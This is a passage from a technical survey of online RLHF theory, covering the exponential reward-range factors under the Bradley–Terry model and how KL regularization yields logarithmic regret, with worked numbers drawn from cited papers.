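After that, label noise limits accuracy, and only a larger batch improves it. If all the responses came from π0, the coverage factor would stay at 22,026, and the same bound would require about 21,000 batches instead of four.

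Kim and colleagues prove in their main theorem that the distance shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches this noise level, provided each batch is larger than a threshold proportional to C(r0). When r0 is of order η, reaching a distance ε takes about r0²/ε² or C(r0) · log(r0/ε) comparisons in total, whichever is larger, up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, any learner that uses only π0's responses needs about C(r0)/ε² comparisons. Poor coverage therefore mainly adds comparisons at the start of online training, whereas offline it multiplies the number needed for every gain in accuracy.

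Here ε is a distance between parameters. The KL-regularized gap is at most ε²/η, so the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/gap, compared with 1/gap² in the XPO theorem.

The minimum batch size can still be enormous. With d = 100, η = r0 = 5, the most favourable λ of about 1/d, C(r) = e^(2r) and δ = 0.05, the proof's constants require about 90 trillion comparisons per batch to guarantee the halving in the table. The minimum can also grow exponentially with η, since r0 grows in proportion to η for a given reward. This is consistent with the failure of online DPO that Xie and colleagues prove.

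Kim and colleagues propose removing the dependence on C(r0) and λ by drawing half of the data from a fixed distribution of prompts and responses, designed in advance to keep the worst prediction error small. Two rounds of about d·r0²/ε² comparisons are then enough, with the error now weighted by how much each feature varies under π*. But computing this distribution requires the features of every response to every prompt, which is impractical for text.

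Coverage does not always improve under other training methods. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with exact policy-gradient steps. The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/6. A second response has a slightly lower reward and a starting probability of 1/3, and the rest earn nothing. Because policy-gradient steps favour responses that are already likely, the second response's lead over the best one grows at first. Before the policy becomes near-optimal, its coverage of the best response becomes exponentially worse than at the start.

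## Why do the bounds grow with the range of the rewards?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, once one response is much better than another, it wins almost every comparison, and raising its reward further hardly changes the labels. Most regret bounds therefore contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, B, such as XPO's e^(2B).

### How much a label reveals

An error in the win probability becomes an error in the reward difference when divided by the slope of σ, which is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) at a reward difference of z. The smallest slope is the γ in Xiong and colleagues' bounds, and the curvature constant κ is 1/γ, or 2 + e^B + e^(−B). (It has nothing to do with the κ in VPO's bound.)

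The noise in the labels also shrinks as the difference grows. If the judge compares the same pair n times, the variance of the observed win rate is σ(z)(1 − σ(z))/n, which is the slope divided by n. Dividing by the square of the slope gives the variance of the estimated reward difference, 1/(n · slope). The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is therefore proportional to κ. A proof that assumes as much noise as in an even match gives κ² instead.

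| Reward difference | Win probability | 1/slope | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 | The same, assuming the noise of an even match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 | 509 | 647 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 15,000 | 566,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 2.2 million | 12 billion |

In the last row, the learner has to see about 100 upsets, and the worse response wins only once in 22,000 comparisons.

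Chen and colleagues write the factor as exp(R_max), and most work on dueling bandits uses κ. The exponent also varies by convention. If rewards lie between −S and S, their range is 2S, so e^(2S) is the same quantity as e^B here. Whether the factor appears in the regret or in the number of comparisons matters more, because a factor of κ in the regret, as in Xiong and colleagues' bound of (d/γ)√T, becomes κ² in the number of comparisons. Likewise, XPO's e^(2B) becomes e^(4B).

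If rewards lie between 0 and 1, κ is between 4 and 5.1, so it can be absorbed into a constant. In the proof of Wu and colleagues, it appears as the factor e in the error bound 4e · log(NT/δ). (The factor e^(2η) in their regret bound, which Wang and colleagues retain, comes from regularization instead.) But the Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale of the rewards, so rescaling them to fit this interval would change the preference probabilities. If a judge picks the correct answer 99% of the time, the reward difference is 4.6 and κ is at least 101. At 99.9%, κ is at least 1,001.

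### Choosing comparisons that are close

A learner that only has to find the best response doesn't need to know the exact size of large reward differences. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 10 and 9, and a stock answer has a reward of 0. If the judge compares the good responses with each other 15 times, the better one has about a 97% chance of winning most of the comparisons. If the judge instead compares each of them with the stock answer, they win 99.995% and 99.988% of the time. Only wins by the stock answer help to tell the two good responses apart, and collecting 15 such wins takes about 180,000 comparisons.

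Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that some existing algorithms choose uninformative comparisons. VPO draws both responses from the current policy. In their example, one response has a reward of 1, two have a reward of 0, and π0 is uniform. With probability at least 16%, VPO's gap is at least 1/2 in every round from 2 to ½ · e^(ηB), where B is the largest reward the learner considers possible. The learner is unsure how the two poor responses compare with the good one, so its optimism gives them nearly all the probability. VPO then compares them with each other, which reveals nothing about the good one.

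XPO draws the second response from π0, which causes a different problem. In Li and Yan's example, three responses have rewards of 0, B − 2 and B. The policy π0 produces each of the better two with probability 1/k and the worst one almost always. With probability at least 1/64, the gap stays above 0.01 until round k or ½ · e^B, whichever comes first. For B = 10 and a large enough k, that is about 11,000 rounds. The probability and the gap are small but don't shrink as B grows, so a better proof alone cannot remove the exponential factor for this design.

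Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by improving the source of the second response in stages. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works as follows.

1. A fixed policy, the sampler, writes the second response. The first sampler is π0.
2. For T rounds, the current policy writes the first response, and the learner fits the labels with a bonus for policies that it expects to beat the sampler often. The bonus concerns win rates, so large rewards cannot inflate it.
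3. The resulting policy becomes the next sampler, and the learner repeats step 2. There are about B such stages.

Step 2 guarantees a win rate against the sampler close to that of the best policy. To convert this into a guarantee on reward, let a* be the best response, a the learner's and s the sampler's. Chen and colleagues prove that if R(a) − R(s) is at most 1, then

R(a*) − R(a) ≤ 20B · [P(a* beats s) − P(a beats s)].

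Under this condition, a beats s at most 73% of the time. If a* beats s more than 80% of the time, or a beats s less than 45% of the time, their win rates differ by at least 0.05, while their rewards differ by at most B. Otherwise, all the reward differences are small enough that the slope of σ exceeds 1/20.

A policy that has nearly the best possible win rate must therefore either be close to the best reward or have improved on the sampler by more than 1. After about B stages, the sampler is within 1 of the best response on nearly all prompts, and a final stage brings the learner within ε. The total number of comparisons is of order

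d · B⁷ · log|R| / ε²,

where |R| is the number of candidate rewards. The seventh power comes from adding up failures. The inequality contributes one factor of B, the failures accumulate over B stages, and each failure can cost up to B in reward. The loss is thus proportional to B³/√T, which requires B⁶/ε² comparisons per stage, and there are B stages.

At B = 10, B⁷ is 10 million, while κ is only 22,000. B⁷ is always smaller than XPO's e^(4B), but it becomes smaller than e^B only when B is above about 21. The theorem bounds the number of comparisons needed for a good final policy, measured by reward alone with a vanishing KL penalty. It does not bound regret during training.

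Besides a finite reward class, Chen and colleagues assume that win probabilities are linear in d known features of the pair. This assumption is also stronger than it looks, because linear rewards don't give linear win probabilities when σ is nonlinear. An appendix replaces d with a version of the eluder coefficient for win probabilities, but this coefficient may itself grow with κ.

In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, SE-POPO scored 40.12 on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.23 for XPO and 36.10 for iterative DPO. But the implementation drew both responses from the latest policy and dropped part of the bonus, so the result is little evidence about the staged sampler. In a separate test closer to the theory, drawing the second response from π0 instead of the current policy reduced the win rate against the starting model only from 91.2% to 89.4% after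 three iterations of DPO, while the average reward fell much more, from −0.02 to −2.63. (The paper's table swaps these two rewards, but its main results and discussion support this order.) A win rate against a weak opponent is therefore a poor measure of further improvement, as expected from the slope of σ.

### Weighting each comparison by its information

For linear rewards, part of the factor disappears if the learner weights past comparisons differently when measuring its uncertainty. The earlier analyses use the matrix V, the sum of zzᵀ over past feature differences z, which gives lopsided and close comparisons the same weight. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a matrix H that weights each zzᵀ by the slope of σ at the estimated reward difference.

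The error in the parameters, measured with H, is of order √d, up to logarithms, with no factor of κ. Every slope is at least 1/κ, so H is at least V/κ, and converting the error back to V introduces a factor of √κ. Earlier proofs measured the error with V from the start, which introduced a factor of κ. The regret bound therefore improves from dκ√T to d√(κT), where regret counts the average reward of both responses and includes no KL penalty. The new bound has no separate start-up term, but the factor of √κ remains however long training runs. For d = 10 and B = 10, the average regret per round given by d√(κT) falls to 1 after 2.2 million comparisons, compared with 49 billion for dκ√T.

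The algorithm also avoids refitting the reward to all past data. It approximates the loss on the newest comparison by a quadratic and takes one step, using H as a summary of the earlier data. Time and memory per round therefore stay constant as the data grow. In tests on 6,400 actively chosen comparisons, Li and colleagues trained a Llama-based reward model in 1,489 seconds with 70.4% accuracy, while maximum likelihood took 4,982 seconds and reached 69.8%. With a Qwen model, the time saved was similar, and accuracy was 67.1% for their algorithm and 67.3% for maximum likelihood, so the clear benefit is speed. These tests replaced H with an approximation that requires less computation.

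### Moving the factor into a start-up cost

Multiplying the whole bound by √κ is still pessimistic, because a successful learner eventually compares good responses with each other. Their rewards are nearly equal, so the slope of σ at their difference is close to its maximum of 1/4. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) uses this fact to remove κ from the leading term for general reward classes with a bounded covering number. Its setting has a fixed set of responses and no prompts.

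Their algorithm, GINOP, keeps every candidate reward whose log-likelihood is close to the best. For each pair, ω(a,b) is the largest disagreement among these candidates about R(a) − R(b). The algorithm then picks the pair that maximizes

R̂(a) + R̂(b) + ω(a,b).

Since ω(a,a) = 0, the bonus discourages comparing a response with itself. The average regret of the two chosen responses, ρ, is at most the value of ω for that pair. The rest of the proof separates informative rounds from rounds with high regret.

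1. The true rewards of the chosen responses differ by at most 2ρ. The slope of σ at that difference is therefore at least 1/4 − ρ/2, so a label can be uninformative only if the round's regret is large.
2. The total regret is then at most 2·Σ√slope·ω + √2·Σ√ρ·ω.
3. The first sum weights each disagreement by how informative the label is, so it needs no κ. It is of order √(T · log N · d_σ), where N is the covering number at width 1/T of the class of log-loss differences and d_σ is an adapted eluder dimension.
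4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second sum is at most the square root of Σω² times the square root of the regret itself. Here κ does enter, because Σω² is of order κ · log N · d_σ².
5. Solving the resulting quadratic inequality gives a regret of order √(T · log N · d_σ) + κ · log N · d_σ².

Unlike the ordinary eluder dimension, d_σ measures the fit to earlier pairs by the expected excess log-loss. It measures the error on a new pair by the squared error in the reward difference times the slope of σ at the true difference. The two quantities are nearly proportional for small errors, so comparing them doesn't introduce a factor of κ. The ordinary eluder dimension must grow with κ even when rewards are linear, according to a proof by Bakhtiari and colleagues that Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite.

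Bakhtiari and colleagues proposed counting only candidates close to the truth. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that this leaves out the rounds before the estimate gets close. Getting close requires an estimate that is accurate on every response, but the earlier proof establishes accuracy only on the responses the learner chose. An estimate can be accurate on those and stay wrong on others forever, so the regret from the omitted rounds can grow in proportion to T.

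For linear rewards, d_σ is of order d up to logarithmic factors, with an extra factor that grows only linearly with the range. The regret is then of order d√T + κd³. The leading term matches a lower bound for comparisons and the upper bound that Russo and Van Roy proved for direct rewards. For kernel methods, whose rewards are linear in possibly infinitely many features, κ also appears only in the start-up term, though Kayal and colleagues had already removed it from the leading term in 2025 with a more complicated algorithm. Other classes can be hard for reasons unrelated to σ, as in the earlier example with 1,024 candidates, where d_σ is still at least 1,023.

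The start-up term, κd³, is 22 million for d = 10 and B = 10, and d√T exceeds it only after about 5 trillion comparisons. Until about 220 million comparisons, the bound of Li and colleagues is the smaller of the two, ignoring constants. Actual start-up regret may be lower than the bound suggests, since GINOP had lower regret than three earlier algorithms in simulations with ten features, 30 responses and 2,000 rounds. With ten features, κd³ is at least 4,000, which exceeds the number of rounds, so the theorem cannot explain the result.

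### When are comparisons as informative as ratings?

If rewards are linear and regret counts only reward, averaged over both responses, comparisons are as informative as direct ratings in the long run, up to logarithmic factors. For general reward classes, the leading term of GINOP's bound has the same form as Russo and Van Roy's bound for ratings. However, no matching lower bound shows that this term is the best possible, and d_σ may differ from the ordinary eluder dimension.

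An exponential start-up term is not always necessary either. Li and Yan's own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. With A responses, no prompts and no KL penalty, its regret is of order (A^(3/2) · B^(3/2) + A² · B) · √T. GINOP's bound for the same problem, treated as linear with one feature per response, includes the exponential start-up term κA³.

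With a KL penalty, the conclusion can change, because the Gibbs policy depends on how much better one response is than another. Suppose π0 gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 10 and 0, and η = 0.1. The Gibbs policy then chooses the better one 73% of the time. To reduce the regularized gap to 0.0001, the learner must know the difference in rewards to within about 0.1, which takes 2.2 million comparisons. If it could observe ratings with a noise variance of 1, about 400 ratings would be enough.

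In this two-response example, the gap after a large number n of comparisons is of order η · e^((1−η)B)/n. The gap itself therefore grows exponentially with B when η is well below 1. This growth disappears when η is 1 or more, because the Gibbs policy then rarely uses the worse response. Li and Yan's bound for the penalized objective shows a similar pattern. Under a further assumption about how π0 relates to the judge's preferences, their regret bound grows as T^((1+η)/(1+2η)). The exponent is 0.52 at η = 10, close to the square-root rate, but 0.92 at η = 0.1.

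## How does KL regularization turn square-root regret into logarithmic regret?

The proofs of square-root regret bound each round's loss by a multiple of the error in the estimated reward. With a KL penalty, a small error causes a loss proportional only to its square. If the error in round t is 1/√t, the sum of the errors over T rounds grows like √T, but the sum of their squares grows like log T. After a million rounds, the sums are about 2,000 and 14.4.

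### Why the loss is quadratic

Let R̂ be the estimated reward, π̂ its Gibbs policy, and Δ = R̂ − R* the error. The loss J(π*) − J(π̂) equals (1/η) · KL(π̂‖π*), by the identity derived earlier. To express this divergence in terms of Δ, let q_s be the Gibbs policy of the reward R* + sΔ, so that q_0 = π* and q_1 = π̂. Let Z_s be the normalizing constant of q_s, and let E_s and Var_s be the mean and variance over responses drawn from q_s.

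1. The formula for the Gibbs policy gives log(π̂/π*) = ηΔ − log Z_1 + log Z_0. Averaging over responses from π̂ gives KL(π̂‖π*) = η·E_1[Δ] − (log Z_1 − log Z_0).
2. The derivative of log Z_s with respect to s is η·E_s[Δ], and the derivative of E_s[Δ] is η·Var_s(Δ).
3. Integration by parts then turns the expression in step 1 into η² · ∫ s·Var_s(Δ) ds, with s running from 0 to 1.

Dividing by η gives, for each prompt,

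J(π*) − J(π̂) = η · ∫ s·Var_s(Δ) ds ≤ (η/2) · max over s of Var_s(Δ).

A variance is never larger than the mean square, so the loss is at most η/2 times the mean squared error under one of the policies q_s. *Sharp Analysis* (Zhao et al., 2024) proves this bound with η in place of η/2.

Suppose two responses have true rewards 1 and 0, π0 is uniform, and η = 1. The best policy gives the first response 73.1% of the time. A learner that estimates that response's reward as 0.9 gives it 71.1% of the time and loses 0.0010. With an estimate of 0.8, the probability is 69.0% and the loss is 0.0042, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. In the formula, an error of 0.1 gives a variance of about 0.2 · 0.1² = 0.002, and half of that is the loss of 0.001.

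The KL penalty makes the objective smooth around its maximum, so a small change in the policy there barely changes the objective. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-reward response, and a small estimation error can make the learner choose another one. If two responses differ by 0.1 in reward and the learner's estimate of that difference is off by slightly more than 0.1, the learner can lose the full 0.1 every round.

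The variance also suits comparisons because constant shifts in reward affect neither. If the judge compares two independent responses from the same policy, the expected squared error in their reward difference is twice the variance of Δ. With n comparisons from the right policy, this error is of order log N/n, so the loss is of order η·log N/n, and reaching a loss of ε takes about η·log N/ε comparisons. But the right policy is some q_s between π̂ and π*, and the learner doesn't know π*.

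### Two-stage sampling with coverage

Zhao and colleagues solve this problem by assuming that π0 has good coverage, as measured by the constant D² introduced earlier. Their algorithm for comparisons works as follows.

1. The judge compares m pairs of responses from π0, and the learner fits a first reward estimate.
2. The learner computes the Gibbs policy of this estimate.
3. The judge compares n pairs of responses from that intermediate policy.
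4. The learner refits the reward to all m + n comparisons and returns its Gibbs policy.

The first stage only has to bring the reward error below 1/η on every response, up to a constant for each prompt, which takes m of order η²D² · e^B · log(N/δ). Every reward between the final estimate and the truth is then within 2/η of the first estimate. The weights exp(ηR) and the normalizing constants therefore each differ from those of the first estimate by a factor of at most e², so no policy q_s makes a response more than e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as the intermediate policy does. This means the second stage covers every relevant policy, and n of order (η/ε) · e^B · log(N/δ) is enough.

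Apart from the shared factor e^B · log(N/δ), the bound is η²D² + η/ε, so coverage only contributes an additive term. For η = 2 and D² = 100, the two terms are 400 and 200 at ε = 0.01, and 400 and 2,000 at ε = 0.001. The second term is larger once ε is below 1/(ηD²), which is 0.005 here, and as ε shrinks further the bound scales roughly as 1/ε. Under the local coverage condition of Song and colleagues, however, Zhao and colleagues get a bound proportional to C·η/ε, where poor coverage still multiplies the whole bound.

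The constants are large even for direct ratings, which are more informative than preferences. With a million candidates, rewards between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05, the proof requires about 900,000 ratings in the first stage and 8 million in the second for ε = 0.01. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million feature, the first stage requires at least 9 billion ratings. The algorithm does have the practical advantage of changing the sampling policy only once. In simulations with five responses and ten features, splitting the data equally between the two stages gave a much smaller loss than sampling only from π0.

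### The lower bound

No algorithm can improve on the 1/ε rate for every class, because the lower bound given earlier is the smaller of η·log N/ε and log N/ε². This bound comes from the example with M prompts, each with one response of reward 0 and one of reward c, where log N is proportional to M.

A label from one of these pairs carries little information when c is small. Zhao and colleagues show that the KL divergence between its distributions under the two possible answers is at most c². The learner therefore needs about 1/c² comparisons for each prompt, or M/c² in total. If π0 is uniform and the learner cannot tell which response is better, the best it can do is to keep giving both equally often. Its loss on that prompt is then

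(1/η) · log cosh(ηc/2), where cosh(z) = (e^z + e^(−z))/2.

For small ηc, the loss is close to ηc²/8. Setting it equal to ε makes c² proportional to ε/η, so the learner needs on the order of M/c², or ηM/ε, comparisons. For large ηc, the loss is close to c/2, as it would be without a penalty. Then c is proportional to ε, and the learner needs on the order of M/ε² comparisons. The change between these two rates happens when ε is around 1/η.

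| η | Loss for c = 0.1 | Quadratic approximation, ηc²/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 10 | 0.0120 | 0.0125 |
| 100 | 0.043 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.049 | 1.25 |
| No penalty | 0.05 | – |

With a weak penalty, the quadratic bound still holds but is no longer useful, because the learner loses at most c/2 if it gives both responses equally often.

### Optimism in place of coverage

In *Logarithmic Regret* (2025), Zhao and colleagues remove the coverage assumption by making the learner optimistic. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, uses direct ratings. Each round, it fits R̂ to these ratings by least squares and adds a bonus b = min{1, βU}, where U is the uncertainty ratio of a single response and β bounds the in-sample error. It then samples one response from π_t, the Gibbs policy of R̂ + b.

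1. **Keep the whole loss.** The proofs of square-root regret discard a negative KL term, which leaves twice the average bonus as the bound. Zhao and colleagues keep the normalizing constants and differentiate with respect to the reward, which gives a quadratic expression like the one above. The error is now Δ = R̂ + b − R*.
2. **Make the error non-negative.** The true reward fits the past ratings nearly as well as R̂ does, so by the definition of U, the two differ by at most βU on any response. With high probability, R̂ + b is therefore at least R* for every response in every round.
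3. **Replace q_s with the current policy.** As s increases, q_s shifts towards responses with a larger Δ. Since Δ is never negative, these responses also have a larger Δ². The mean of Δ² is therefore largest at s = 1, where q_s is π_t, the policy that generates the next response.
4. **Add up the squares.** Since Δ is at most 2b, the loss in each round is at most 4η times the mean of b² under π_t. The sum of min{1, U²} is at most the eluder dimension d, so the squared bonuses add up to about β²d.

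With β² = 16·log(NT/δ), the regret is of order

η · d · log(NT/δ).

(The theorem gives this value for β, but the proof uses it for β².) The proof avoids √T because it never sums the bonuses themselves, which would require applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality over T rounds.

Step 3 uses optimism in place of coverage. Without optimism, the current policy may rarely produce the responses whose reward estimates are most wrong. Suppose two responses both have reward 1, π0 is uniform, and η = 10. A learner that estimates the first reward as 0 and the second correctly gives the first response with probability only 0.005%. The mean squared error under its policy is then 0.000045, and η times this is 0.00045, but the actual loss is 0.069, about 150 times as much. The learner would also rarely see the response that could correct its mistake. If it instead overestimated the first reward by 1, it would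 give that response almost every time, and the next ratings would reveal the error.

The bound is logarithmic in T if the class is finite and its eluder dimension d doesn't grow with T. For linear rewards with k features, both d and the logarithm of the covering number at width 1/T grow like k·log T, so the bound is of order η·k²·log²T.

### From ratings to comparisons

Zhao and colleagues discuss comparisons only in a remark, where they state that known techniques extend their results. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) carry out such an extension in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* for a finite class of Bradley–Terry rewards between 0 and 1. The current policy generates one response, and the previous round's policy generates the other. The bonus for a response measures how uncertain its reward is relative to responses from the previous policy. The next comparison is between these two kinds of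 response, so the judge's labels reduce this uncertainty.

Their regret bound for the KL penalty is again of order η·d·log(NT/δ), where d is now the eluder dimension for pairs. The bound counts only the first response's loss, but the second response comes from a policy whose loss was already counted one round earlier, so counting both only about doubles the bound. Rewards are restricted to between 0 and 1 because a larger range would bring back the exponential factors.

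Computing the bonus for a neural network remains difficult, for the same reason as finding the enhancer in the first analyses.

### Covering the bonuses in the multi-step version

So far, a whole response has counted as a single decision. Zhao and colleagues also analyse decisions with H steps, where each choice affects the situation at the next step. The learner works backwards from the last step, estimating a value function for each step that gives the expected future reward, minus penalties, after each possible choice. At step h, it fits a function to the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next situation, then adds a bonus.

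The multi-step analysis needs bounded covering numbers for more classes than the single-step analysis does. In the single-step problem, the learner fits its estimate to ratings, which don't depend on any bonus. In the multi-step problem, the targets at step h contain the fitted function and the bonus from step h + 1. The learner computes both from the same data, so the concentration argument has to hold for every target they could produce. The union bound therefore covers the functions at step h, the functions at step h + 1, and the possible bonuses at step h + 1. The covering numbers of these three classes multiply, so their logarithms add.

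The bonus class can be the largest of these classes. For a linear class with 100 features, a value function has 100 parameters, but its bonus, β·√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), depends on a symmetric matrix Σ with 5,050 separate entries. A direct net over these matrices makes the logarithm of the covering number about 50 times as large as it is for the value functions. For general classes, Zhao and colleagues assume that some finite class contains all the bonuses and cite earlier work for ways to construct one.

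The multi-step theorem also requires Bellman completeness, which means that for any function in the class for step h + 1, the value it implies one step earlier must belong to the class for step h. As stated, this assumption does not cover functions with a bonus added, but the algorithm's targets include a bonus. The regression is correctly specified only if the assumption also covers those functions.

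To bound the regret, Zhao and colleagues start from the optimal policy and replace it with the learned policy one step at a time. Each replacement changes a single decision, so the quadratic argument applies to it. But an estimate at one step inherits errors from all later steps, and squaring their sum costs extra factors of H. The result is of order

η · H² · d · log(N′TH/δ),

where N′ is the product of the three class sizes and d is the sum of the eluder dimensions over all steps. If each token of a 100-token response counts as a step, H² is 10,000, and the sum inside d can contribute another factor of 100.

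### Why the gain fades as the penalty weakens

The older square-root argument still applies to KL-UCB, so the algorithm's regret is at most the smaller of η·d·L and √(d·L·T), ignoring constants, where L = log(NT/δ). The logarithmic bound is smaller only when T exceeds η²·d·L. For d = 100 and L = 30, this threshold is 12,000 rounds at η = 2, 300,000 at η = 10, and 30 million at η = 100. If a developer weakens the penalty as training continues, so that η grows at least as fast as √T, the logarithmic bound may never become the smaller one.

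The change from square-root to logarithmic regret is a property of the problem, not just of the proof. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows this in the simplest case, which has a single prompt, K possible responses and direct ratings. It proves the following bounds for a version of KL-UCB, up to logarithmic factors other than log T.

| Penalty | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound for any algorithm |
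|---|---|---|
| η ≤ √(T/K) | ηK·log²T | ηK·log(T/(η²K)) |
| η ≥ √(T/K) | √(KT·log T) | √(KT) |

For a fixed η, the worst-case regret grows like √(KT) for about the first η²K rounds and roughly logarithmically after that. In simulations with four responses and a million rounds, the worst-case regret without a penalty grew like √T. With a penalty, the growth slowed over time, more so for smaller η. The largest finite η in the simulations was 500, which equals the threshold √(T/K).

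The upper bound also shows that using the covering number can make a regret bound looser than necessary. For K unrelated responses, both the eluder dimension and log N are of order K·log T, so the general theorem of Zhao and colleagues gives ηK²·log²T. Ji and colleagues avoid one factor of K by estimating each response's reward separately. The bonus for a response tried n times is √(2·log(TK/δ)/n), which requires a union bound only over responses and rounds, not over whole reward functions.

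A response's squared bonuses add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, so K responses contribute about K·log T. However, the regret depends on the average squared bonus under π_t, whereas this sum uses the responses the learner drew. A standard concentration inequality (Azuma–Hoeffding) would allow a difference of order √T between the two, which is too large for a logarithmic bound. Ji and colleagues instead use an inequality that depends on the variance. The variance is small whenever the squared bonuses are small, so the difference is only about the square root of the sum.

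The lower-bound construction gives about half of the responses rewards slightly above or below 1/2. After t rounds, the learner has tried a typical response about t/K times, so it cannot detect differences smaller than about √(K/t). Confusing two such rewards adds about η/t to the round's regret for each response, because the penalty keeps each response's probability near 1/K. With K/2 uncertain responses, the regret in round t is of order ηK/t, and summing over rounds gives logarithmic regret. To use one set of problems for all rounds, the proof draws the rewards from a continuous range, so that at every t some differences are still too small to detect.

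For text, K would be the number of possible responses, so the learner needs a reward class that relates the rewards of different responses. The general upper bound for such classes still contains the product of d and log N, and the single-prompt result shows that this product can be too large by a factor of K.

### Other divergences

The quadratic argument does not depend on the KL divergence specifically. Wu and colleagues replace it with an f-divergence, the average of f(π/π0) over responses from π0, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x·log x gives the usual penalty. Their optimistic algorithm has regret of order

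η · C · d · log(NT/δ),

where C measures how strongly the best policy reacts to a change in the reward. Writing x for the ratio π/π0, C is the largest value of 1/(x·f″(x)) over the policies and responses that the reward class allows.

| Divergence | f(x) | 1/(x·f″(x)) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (reverse) KL | x·log x | 1 | 1 |
| KL mixed with chi-squared | x·log x + (x − 1)² | 1/(1 + 2x) | Between 1/3 and 1 |
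| Jensen–Shannon | x·log x − (x + 1)·log((x + 1)/2) | 1 + x | At least 2 |
| Forward KL | −log x | x | The largest ratio π/π0 |

Adding the chi-squared term improves the bound by at most a factor of three, because every policy has some response with x ≤ 1. Forward KL can make the bound far worse. Suppose π0 gives a response with reward 1 only 0.1% of the time and otherwise gives one with reward 0. At η = 10, the best policy under forward KL gives the good response about 90% of the time, so C is at least 900. The bound is still logarithmic in T, but it contains the kind of coverage ratio that optimism was meant to remove.

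The theorem requires f′ to have an inverse and to be undefined at zero, so that the best policy gives every response a positive probability. This excludes total variation, whose f′ has no inverse, and the pure chi-squared divergence, whose f′ is defined at zero.

In simulations with ten responses and 25 features, the mixed penalty led to smaller losses than KL, as expected from the constants. But each loss is measured against the best policy for its own objective, so this does not show that the mixed penalty produces better responses. Wu and colleagues also propose a method that needs no uncertainty bonus and samples responses whose probabilities are highly sensitive to reward errors. They prove that its loss shrinks like 1/T, but only in the limit of large T, whereas the regret bound holds for any number of rounds.

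### Private labels

Randomly flipping labels to protect raters' privacy slows learning but does not change the regret rate. Wu and colleagues study a scheme in which a rater reports the true preference with probability α = e^p/(1 + e^p), where a smaller p means more privacy. At p = 1, 73% of labels are true. The flips shrink the difference between any two win probabilities by a factor of 2α − 1, so n private labels give about as much information as (2α − 1)²·n ordinary ones, which is about a fifth of n at p = 1 and 1/400 of n at p = 0.1.

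For a fixed η and reward range, the optimistic algorithm of Wu and colleagues has regret of order d·log(NT)/(e^p − 1)². This form is suitable only for small p, because the bound would go to zero as p grows and privacy disappears. The flipping probability gives a factor of 1/(2α − 1)², which correctly approaches 1 in that limit. Without flipping, the result becomes a logarithmic bound for ordinary comparisons, which they describe as the first of its kind. The bound covers only the exploring policy, which generates one of the two responses in each round. The other response comes from the Gibbs policy of the reward estimate without a bonus.

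## Can the learner do without deliberate exploration?

The optimistic algorithms need a bonus for uncertainty, which is hard to compute for a neural network. Greedy sampling drops the bonus, and the learner uses the Gibbs policy of its current estimate. Without a KL penalty, a greedy learner always picks the response with the highest estimated reward, so it may never retry a good response that does badly in its first few comparisons. With the penalty, the learner keeps trying every response that π0 can produce. Wu and colleagues use this fact to prove logarithmic regret for greedy sampling without any bonus.

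### The bounded likelihood ratio

As noted earlier, rewards between 0 and 1 keep a Gibbs policy's ratio to π0 at or below e^η. The ratio also cannot fall below e^(−η), because exp(ηR) is at least 1 and its average under π0, Z, is at most e^η. So if π_f is the Gibbs policy of any function f with values between 0 and 1, then

e^(−η) ≤ π_f(a|x)/π0(a|x) ≤ e^η.

Every policy that could be optimal satisfies this condition. Under the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, f is the reward. For general preferences, f is the probability that a response beats the equilibrium policy, so it also lies between 0 and 1.

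A greedy learner therefore gives each response at least e^(−η) times its probability under π0. This minimum is 37% of that probability at η = 1 and 0.005% at η = 10. The probabilities that any two such policies assign to a given response differ by a factor of at most e^(2η), which is 7.4 at η = 1 and 485 million at η = 10.

If π0 gives a response with probability one in a million, the upper limit at η = 1 stops any candidate policy from giving it with probability above three in a million. A learner that never finds out how good this response is loses less than 0.000001 per round. The analysis needs no separate assumption that π0 has good coverage, because the penalty stops the best policy from putting much probability on responses that π0 hardly ever gives.

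### Greedy sampling with comparisons

Wu and colleagues' algorithm starts from π0 and follows the usual loop, sampling the second response from π0 in every round. For general preferences, each new policy is the equilibrium policy of the fitted preference function. In their simulations, they computed this equilibrium by starting from some policy π and repeatedly replacing it with the policy proportional to π0(a) · exp(η · P(a beats π)) until it stopped changing.

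For both preference models, their theorems give a regret of order

e^η · d · log(NT/δ),

where d is the eluder dimension for pairs and the regret counts only the policy that writes the first response. For general preferences, this was the first logarithmic bound, and it reduces the number of comparisons from the 1/ε² of Ye and colleagues to about 1/ε.

The Bradley–Terry proof starts from the quadratic bound on the loss, then uses the likelihood ratio to express the error in terms of the pairs the learner samples. The proof for general preferences is harder because the strongest opponent depends on the learner's policy.

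1. Let π̂ be the learner's policy and π̃ the opponent that does best against it in the true game. The Nash gap is at most the amount a player facing π̃ could gain by switching from π̂ to the best reply.
2. With the opponent fixed at π̃, a response's true chance of beating π̃ plays the role of a reward. The learner's policy is the Gibbs policy of a slightly different reward, the estimated chance of beating π̂. The gap is at most η times the mean squared difference between these two rewards.
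3. Part of that difference comes from errors in the estimated preferences, and the rest comes from having π̂ as the opponent instead of π̃.
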